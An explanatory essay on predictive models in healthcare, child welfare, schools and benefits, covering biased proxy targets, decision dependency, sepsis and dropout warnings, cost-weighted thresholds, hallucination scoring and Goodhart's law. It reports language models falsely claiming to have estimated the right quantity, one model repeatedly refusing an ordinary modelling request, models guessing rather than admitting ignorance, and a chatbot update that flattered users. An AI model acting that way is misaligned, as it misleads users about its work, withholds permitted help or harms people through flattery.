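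In healthcare, they could check the answer using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital with only cost to train on could therefore still have reduced the damage. The result supports leaving out features for a stated reason, such as a close link to spending, but not a general preference for small models.

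### A better target for knee pain

Sometimes the questionable target is an expert's judgment. Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might have causes outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss some of the damage.

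A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would also miss whatever they missed. In a 2021 study, Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported. They used knee X-rays from 4,172 patients and set aside 1,295 of the patients for testing. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's score for 43%. The score also accounted for more of the differences in pain by income and education than the grade did. Much of the pain that the grade left unexplained therefore seems to have a cause in the knee.

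The unexplained part of the disparity narrowed, but the patients were in as much pain as before. They could benefit through surgery, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it had both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage by the network's score instead of the standard grade, the potentially eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether surgery would help these patients. The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it depended on.

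The benefit of the new target also depended on the diversity of the training data. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for much less of the racial difference than networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. Suitable data were also harder to find, because hospitals store many X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation but seldom with the patient's own account of the pain.

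### When a proxy is good enough

Whether a proxy is acceptable depends on the decision. If the hospital only wanted to forecast next year's budget, cost would be exactly what it needed to predict, and a model would be right to predict the difference between $1,000 and $800. The same cost data become a biased target once the hospital uses them to choose patients.

When a proxy is used to choose patients, a reasonable test is how many decisions its bias would change. In the example, group B patients lose out if their need lies between four conditions (4,000 / 1,000) and five (4,000 / 800). If the cost per condition in group B were $980, the range would be only 4 to about 4.08. If need were measured on a finer scale than whole conditions, that would probably affect few people, and the hospital might reasonably accept it, but at $800 it should look for another target.

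To make that calculation, the hospital needs some independent evidence of how sick patients are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people if measuring it for everyone would cost too much. A subset too small to train a model may still be large enough to compare candidate models. A hospital could fully examine a few hundred patients from each group, including patients with low past spending. Researchers have also built tools for comparing candidate targets. None of these methods corrects for past decisions that changed the outcomes themselves, such as treatment that prevented an illness.

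For some constructs, such as undetected crime, developers may be unable to get even a small reliable sample. They can then simulate the true outcome under several plausible assumptions and check whether the same choice of features does well under all of them. They can also be wary of features, such as past spending and police district, that have more to do with how the record came about than with the construct. These methods make the assumptions visible but can't confirm them. Fogliato and colleagues warn that researchers cannot correct the bias in arrests from the police data they used without other evidence.

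A court could also describe its score as a prediction of rearrest rather than of crime. That would be more honest, but it wouldn't make the chance of rearrest a good reason to detain somebody. Jacobs and Wallach go further and argue that people should not use a measurement at all if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

Adebamowo and colleagues point out that a valid measure can still measure the wrong thing. The hospital programmes assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care. Even a perfect record of need would not show whether that was true.

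## When an accurate prediction does not lead to a good decision

Whether extra care helps the sickest patients most depends on what the care changes. Training data seldom show this, because they record only what happened after earlier decisions. Suppose a child protection agency investigated most of the dangerous cases reported to it, and its investigations kept many of those children from further harm. A model trained on the agency's records would rate similar cases as fairly safe. This is an example of decision dependency, in which past decisions changed the outcomes recorded in the data.

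### The recorded risk and the risk if nobody acts

Zhang and Coston describe the problem in the notation of causal inference. X is what the agency knows when a referral comes in. T is 1 if the agency investigates and 0 if it does not. Y is the recorded outcome, here 1 if the child later comes to harm and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have without an investigation, and Y(1) is the outcome with one.

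A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the share of similar children who came to harm under the agency's past mix of decisions. To decide whether to investigate, a worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the share who would come to harm if the agency left them all alone.

These two quantities can rank cases in opposite orders. In this invented example, investigation prevents most of the harm in "responsive" cases and none of it in "unresponsive" ones:

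| | Responsive cases | Unresponsive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if ignored | 60% | 20% |
| Risk if investigated | 10% | 20% |
| Share investigated in the past | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded risk | 15% | 20% |

The recorded risk of the responsive cases is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, so they rank below the unresponsive ones. Suppose there are 1,000 of each and the agency can investigate 1,000 in total. If it ranks cases by recorded risk, it investigates the unresponsive ones, and 600 + 200 = 800 children come to harm. If it ranks them by the risk if ignored, it investigates the responsive ones, and 100 + 200 = 300 children come to harm. A model that predicts the recorded risk would still pass any test against the old records, as the perfect cost model did.

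The size of the error follows from the definitions:

E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × (average harm prevented among the cases investigated)

For the responsive cases, the error is 0.9 × 50 = 45 percentage points. It is therefore largest where people used to act often and effectively. Retraining doesn't necessarily help either. After a year of ignoring the responsive cases, the agency would record a 60% risk for them and put them first. After a year of investigating them all, it would record a 10% risk and put them last again.

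Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* recounts how something similar nearly happened with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors were to use it to decide whom to admit to hospital. The model treated a history of asthma as a sign of lower risk, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent patients with asthma home.

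In that case, the deaths would at least have alerted somebody. Zezulka and Genin think the opposite error is more insidious. If an employment service denies people training because a model predicts they are unlikely to find work, some of them will stay unemployed for lack of training, and the prediction will look correct.

### Learning from the cases left alone

Nobody can observe what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation. The agency can estimate it from the cases it left alone, but only under certain assumptions:

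- **Consistency:** if the agency left a case alone, the recorded outcome is Y(0).
- **No interference:** a child's outcome does not depend on decisions about other children.
- **Conditional ignorability:** among cases with the same X, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation.
- **Overlap:** for every X that needs a prediction, the agency had some chance of leaving the case alone.

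It then follows that

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from consistency. In practice, the developer trains the model only on cases the agency did not investigate. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 responsive cases were not investigated and 60 of those ended in harm, so the model correctly estimates 60%. Another method, inverse-propensity weighting, also uses only the uninvestigated cases but gives more weight to the kinds of cases the agency rarely left uninvestigated, so each of these 100 would count ten times.

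Ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend. A call handler may hear something in a caller's voice that never reaches the database. If handlers had used such cues to leave the mildest cases alone, perhaps only 30 of the 100 would have ended in harm. The model would then estimate 30% for the whole group, and nobody could detect the mistake from the records. Overlap fails if every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, because there are then no data on the risk of sending such a patient home. The method therefore has the least usable data where professionals acted most consistently, which is often where the correction matters most.

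Even a correct estimate of E[Y(0) | X] measures the risk if no one acts, not the benefit of acting. A case with a 70% risk whether or not anyone investigates would rank above lower-risk cases that an investigation would help, although investigating it would achieve nothing. An agency that wanted to prevent as much harm as possible would need E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected difference that acting makes. An agency that wanted to give priority to the people in most danger might still rank by risk. For example, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes giving some priority in kidney or liver allocation to the patients who would die soonest without a transplant.

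### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts tend to follow an AI agent's suggestions about framing, so it matters whether the agent recognises decision dependency. Zhang and Coston tested six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

Each request described a dataset on child welfare referrals, patients in a care programme, or people who might join a job-training scheme, and asked for code to build a predictive model. In each case the right target was the outcome without the intervention. The researchers wrote seven versions of the request, from no guidance to a full specification, and sent every version to each model 30 times per dataset. The table shows, for three of the versions, the share of responses whose code estimated the right target.

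| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

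The newer models can clearly fix the problem, but the plain description that led them to do so mentioned that screening might protect children and so change later outcomes. An analyst who can write that sentence has already noticed that the decision affects the outcome. Without it, the request asked for a model of repeat referrals to "inform future screening decisions", and most responses provided just that. They did so even though the request also included the information they needed, which was that investigated families received counselling and home visits.

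Many of the newer models' responses described the problem but did not fix it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of child welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Among these, 63 of the 86 child welfare responses and all 21 employment responses warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. Someone who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss that warning. The older models made a worse mistake, sometimes claiming to have estimated the right quantity when they had not. Across the three versions of the request that described the setting and the target in plain language, 8.1% of the older models' responses made such misleading claims, compared with 0.15% of the newer models' responses.

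The healthcare result probably matters least, although it looks the worst. Only 0.9% of those patients had joined the care programme, so for most kinds of patient the recorded outcome would be almost the same as the outcome without the programme. In the child welfare data, by contrast, the agency had investigated about half of all cases. The high employment score may also overstate the models' ability. The job-training data are famous in causal inference, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the literature was in the models' training data.

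The researchers judged the code without running it and used synthetic records for two of the three settings, so the rates may differ in real projects. Correct code also depends on assumptions that somebody has to check. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models named one of the necessary assumptions in 21% of correct responses, compared with 2.4% for the older models. One older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 43 times to build a child welfare model, objecting to ranking individual families.

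### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Past decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Epic, a large American hospital software company, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63.

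Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked into when the model made its correct predictions. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers therefore scored the model three times, each time counting only the predictions made before a certain point:

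| Predictions counted | AUC | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A precision of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random when the base rate is 4.9%. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from orders such as antibiotics, which staff place when they already suspect sepsis, so an alert at that point is correct but nearly useless. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations, which work differently, had published evidence that the model benefited patients.

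Epic has since built a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis. When the model caught a case before staff did, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

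So better design removed most of this flaw. But at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the new model flags still do not develop sepsis. The test also left out patients who fell ill within an hour of assessment and had no blood count yet, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. It measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

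### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

A warning can also change little even when it comes years in advance. From 2012, Wisconsin's education department predicted how likely pupils in grades 5 to 8 were to finish high school on time. It based each score on more than 40 features, such as test results, family income and school size, and classed pupils as low, moderate or high risk.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 83% in the moderate category and under 70% in the high-risk one. The AUC was 0.80. These are good results for a prediction made four years ahead, but they can't show whether the warnings helped. If schools had helped every flagged student graduate on time, the system's predictions would have looked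 very inaccurate.

To estimate the effect of a warning, the researchers compared students on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students had almost identical scores, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off probably came from the label and the help it triggered. Students who barely qualified for the label were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12 points. The study did not detect a benefit, but it did not rule out a large one. Five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off, and those at much higher risk might have gained more or less.

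One possible reason for a small effect is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. The scores could also misdirect that help. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave White students a score of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached these White students before other students who were just as likely to graduate.

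Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on every feature and another only on facts about schools and districts, and used each to select the 11% of students at highest risk. Of the students selected with individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those selected with only school and district data. If an intervention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, it works equally well in either group. The state could also spend the money on smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't allocate using individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts.

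That conclusion depends on the intervention working as well at 68% as at 61%, which nobody has tested. The school-based method also misses struggling students in successful schools. It works because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income, so the researchers caution against using it in a place like New York City. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs.

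### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics consider cases like these typical of a whole class of systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Bail scores, loan models and Wisconsin's individual scores fit this definition, but a ranking of schools would not.

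The researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and examined eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. They also picked out seven flaws, from a reading of more than 100 papers according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a post about the work. They concluded that all seven flaws applied to all eight applications. The examples below come from the eight and from elsewhere:

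| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A judge sets higher bail for a defendant with a high predicted risk, and the higher bail itself makes reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from the construct | A health programme uses cost to stand for need |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Some courts use a bail tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detain too many people |
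| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two features predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Groups fare differently in ways that redesign can't fix | If base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot give two groups equal false positive rates |
| People cannot contest the decision | Dutch authorities wrongly accused some 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, often on incorrect data |
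| People respond to the rule | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed younger, which discourages looking after them |

Some economists have argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. But Wang and colleagues found no such problem among the applications they studied. Predicting can also narrow the choice of action. A court that predicts who will miss a hearing may settle for detaining those people and never consider reminding them to come.

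Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, and they supply a list of questions for this purpose. At present, critics have to prove harm. The 2023 draft called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 journal version says instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

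The evidence supports the demand more strongly than the general verdict. The researchers chose the eight applications for their importance, so the sample can't show how common the flaws are elsewhere. In some cases the evidence that a flaw applied was partial or circumstantial, often because the developer had published little. That secrecy is a good reason to put the burden on developers. But the sepsis model, which the researchers cite for its poor accuracy, improved greatly after a redesign. Finding a flaw in a system also doesn't show that the alternative is better.

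### Compared with human judgment and simpler rules

A court or agency that gives up a predictive model still has to decide, usually by human judgment or a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that official rules are often crude. Officials may give a benefit to households below some income because the cutoff seems sensible, add veterans because a lobby asks for it, and never test whether the rule serves its purpose. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a reply to a book that urges people to abandon predictive AI, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that the technology is bad but people are worse.

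Human decisions may also be less tailored to the individual than their defenders suppose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. If so, judges already apply something like an unwritten rule to defendants. The paper notes that whether a better rule would improve on the judges is a separate question.

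This reply has force against several of the seven flaws, since judges can't foresee crime reliably either, and a defendant may find it as hard to contest a hunch as a score. It is weaker against decision dependency. The doctors who sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care knew why those patients were in danger, but the model was fitted only to the outcomes, which were good because of that care. A simple formula fitted to the same outcomes would also have treated asthma as protective, though a doctor could have read the formula, unlike a complex model, and objected.

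The case for prediction is strongest where help is scarce and a mistaken offer does little damage. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over places in training programmes for the unemployed. Some officials would reserve the places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they believe those at highest risk won't benefit. Others would put the highest-risk people first. In earlier work on Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin had found that the highest-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective programmes but stood to gain the most from them. Giving those workers priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. Both groups of officials could see this from predictions of each person's prospects with and without training, but not from a single risk score.

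Predicting an outcome may not be enough to decide how to help someone. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) compares the problem to diagnosis. If a school knows only that a student is predicted to do badly, it can't tell whether to offer tutoring or money.

An agency must also decide whether a better model is the best use of its budget. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two ways of reaching more people in need:

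prediction-access ratio = (marginal value of expanding access) / (marginal value of better prediction)

Suppose seeing 1% more people would let an employment service reach 40 more of those worst off, while a small improvement in its model would let it reach 10 more. The ratio is 4, so the service should hire more caseworkers unless doing so costs more than four times as much as improving the model. If the ratio were below 1 and the costs were equal, it should improve the model. This calculation assumes that offering help to someone who doesn't need it causes no harm, which is reasonable for job advice but not for a child protection investigation. It also counts the people the service reaches, whether or not the help works. To find out whether it works, the service would need a trial, or at least a comparison like the one in Wisconsin.

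## What a single performance score leaves out

A team that has chosen what to predict usually ranks its candidate models by one number, often accuracy. Accuracy weighs all mistakes equally and gives a model no credit for declining to answer. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how the mistakes are spread across people. If a benefits office checks claims every month, 350 mistaken flags could mean one investigation each for 350 people or five each for 70 people, and accuracy would be the same. Any metric computed from the test data also misses harms the data don't record, such as the loss to someone who stops claiming benefits for fear of an investigation.

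### The cost of each kind of mistake

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrongful. Let c_FP be the cost of investigating a legitimate claim, and c_FN the extra cost of missing a wrongful claim instead of catching it. The expected cost of each choice is then:

flag the claim: (1 − p) × c_FP

leave it alone: p × c_FN

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to

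p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the office should flag claims with a probability above 0.5. If missing a wrongful claim costs nine times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold falls to 0.1. The formula works only if the model is calibrated. If only one in ten claims scored 0.3 is wrongful, the office will flag too many people, however carefully it has weighed the costs.

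Only the ratio of the costs matters, so let a missed wrongful claim cost 1 and a needless investigation cost k. The model in the earlier example flagged 500 of 10,000 claims, 350 of them mistakenly, and missed 50 wrongful ones. Its mistakes cost 50 + 350k, while flagging no claims misses all 200 wrongful ones and costs 200. Flagging no claims is better once k exceeds 150 / 350, or about 0.43. Ranking the models by accuracy amounts to setting k to 1, well above that threshold, even if the office has never discussed what a needless investigation costs.

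The office can also move the threshold. Suppose 100 of the 500 flagged claims have a probability of 0.7 and the other 400 have a probability of 0.2. The table gives the total cost of three policies.

| Policy | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Flag the 100 riskiest claims | 133 | 145 | 160 | 220 |
| Flag all 500 | 85 | 225 | 400 | 1,100 |

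When k is 1, flagging the 100 riskiest claims is both the cheapest and the most accurate policy, at 98.4%. So accuracy ranks the policies correctly for an office that considers the two mistakes equally bad. An office with k at 0.1 or 3 would choose the wrong policy if it went by accuracy.

### Who should set the costs

Suppose the office loses £1,000 when it misses a wrongful claim and spends £100 of staff time on each needless investigation. If it counts only its own money, k is 0.1 and the office should flag all 500 claims. If it also counts £400 for the claimant's late rent, lost working hours and worry, k is 0.5 and the office should flag only 100, even though the model and the data are the same.

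Data scientists often make this choice by default. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that defining an objective immediately involves value judgements, and that developers sometimes choose a loss, the measure of error that training minimises, simply because it is easy to compute with. A data scientist can work out what happens at each threshold, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many innocent people a department may investigate. In a public agency, ministers or legislators have a better claim to decide, because voters can hold them responsible. But they get the credit for fraud the department catches and bear little of the harm from needless investigations, so they may set k too low. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend that the people most affected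 help develop the metric from the start.

These people don't have to agree on an exact value for k. In the example, flagging the 100 riskiest claims is the best of the three policies for every k between 0.25 and 2.33, so an auditor who would set k at 0.3 and a claimants' group that would set it at 2 should support the same policy.

Some harms are hard to price. The £400 is an average, and a week's delay that one claimant barely notices could make another lose their home. Many people would also say that falsely accusing someone of fraud is a wrong that recovered money can't make up for, but in a sum of costs, enough recovered money can offset any harm. Laufer and colleagues describe the alternative of writing a minimum ethical standard into the problem as a constraint that any solution has to meet. For example, the office could decide never to stop a payment before an employee has heard from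 the claimant, and then choose the threshold by cost. That rule is also a value judgement, but no amount of recovered money can override it.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A system can also decline to decide. A fraud model could pass a borderline claim to staff without a recommendation, and a language model can answer "I don't know". When accuracy is the metric, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

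Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

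Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 68% on average, with 32 wrong answers. If it answers "I don't know" instead, it gives no wrong answers but scores 60%, so it ranks lower on the leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks (standard tests) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still have ranked "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

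Scoring only partly explains why models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues also show that the first stage of training would produce some errors even if the training text contained none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Their argument about scoring mainly explains why hallucination persists after later training, which often aims to reduce it.

Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" scores 0, the expected score of answering is

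p − λ × (1 − p)

This is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the same threshold as in the fraud example, with λ in place of k. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example drops from 68 points to 36, while the honest one stays at 60.

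Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious their models should be, and no model will be best at every level of caution. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They concede that any standard penalty will be somewhat arbitrary, because an ideal one would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which varies between uses and users.

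*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test of factual knowledge with a penalty of 1, so its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The table uses results from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and all three shares of wrong answers were calculated from the firm's rounded figures.

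| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the index. Carbon scores higher than Opus if a wrong answer loses more than roughly 0.6 points, so a person using a model to brainstorm quiz questions might reasonably prefer Opus, but a person checking drug doses should not. The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. About one in five of Opus's answers were wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 50%.

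OpenAI's newest models guess even more often. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October.

Developers can change these rates without making a model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. But models can also abstain too often. In a 50-question test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain when unsure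 eliminated hallucinations in two older OpenAI models but led them to decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

The hallucination rate can't show why a model was wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models repeat common human misconceptions as well as guess at random, and that a strict answer key may reject a valid answer. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing when a model's confidence is low, but it would do little about a falsehood to which the model assigns a 95% probability.

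### When a measure becomes a target

A metric can be a fair guide to quality until people start trying to raise it. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it, but in most cases the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew attention to this in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

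Thomas and Uminsky argue that the law applies with particular force to machine learning, because training a model consists of optimising a measure. They cite earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that separates four ways in which a measure can fail as a target:

- The measure is partly luck. If a team tests 100 models and picks the one with the highest score, that model was probably lucky as well as good and will do worse on new data.
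- The relationship changes at the extremes. People who enjoy a video site tend to watch more, but someone who watches for ten hours a day may not be enjoying it.
- Raising the measure does not raise the thing it stands for. Good teachers' pupils may do well in tests, but drilling pupils on test questions doesn't make a teacher good.
- People game the measure.

In the 2000s, the government set targets for waiting times in English emergency departments, and some hospitals gamed them. They cancelled operations to move staff to emergency departments, made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were. The cancelled operations harmed people whom the emergency targets did not cover.

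Software can be gamed in the same way. At least 22 American states used essay-grading programs that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. These programs gave good marks to computer-generated nonsense full of sophisticated words.

Thomas and Uminsky write that metrics "can, and will, be gamed". They chose their cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't establish how often it happens, and the evidence for some is contested. For example, they cite a former YouTube engineer, Guillaume Chaslot, who said that optimising watch time encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who distrust other media watch more YouTube. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions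 and links from other sites. Those viewers may already have been looking for such videos.

### Engagement and approval as targets

Milli and colleagues designed a study of Twitter (now X) to separate the effect of its ranking algorithm from that of people's own choices. The algorithm predicted how likely a user was to engage with each post, for example by replying, sharing it or lingering on it, and ranked posts accordingly. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest posts from accounts that the user followed. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order.

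The table shows the difference between the algorithm's posts and the latest posts in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
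| Readers' wish to see more posts like these, all posts | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see more posts like these, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking succeeded in making people spend more time on the site. Users also liked its selection slightly better overall, but it showed them angrier political posts, which they said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. Engagement seems to be a passable proxy for what people value in general, but a bad one in politics.

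One alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten posts each user had rated highest out of about twenty. The selected posts were less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other side and they contained less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new metric could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Breaking ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile one reduced hostility sharply without this side effect.

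The study compared posts at a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone's views for long. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But people who learn that anger gets attention may write angrier posts, and the comparison wouldn't measure this because the latest posts would be angrier too.

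Asking people what they like can also go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI wrote that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. None of its release tests measured over-agreeableness. OpenAI believed that the user ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had kept over-agreeableness in check. This is the company's own explanation, and it had made several changes at once,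 so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. Like the thumbs-up button, it recorded whether people were pleased with the model at the time, and people often enjoy being agreed with. If someone quits a job or stops taking a medicine because a chatbot praised the idea, the harm comes weeks after the rating.

### The case for one score, and for several

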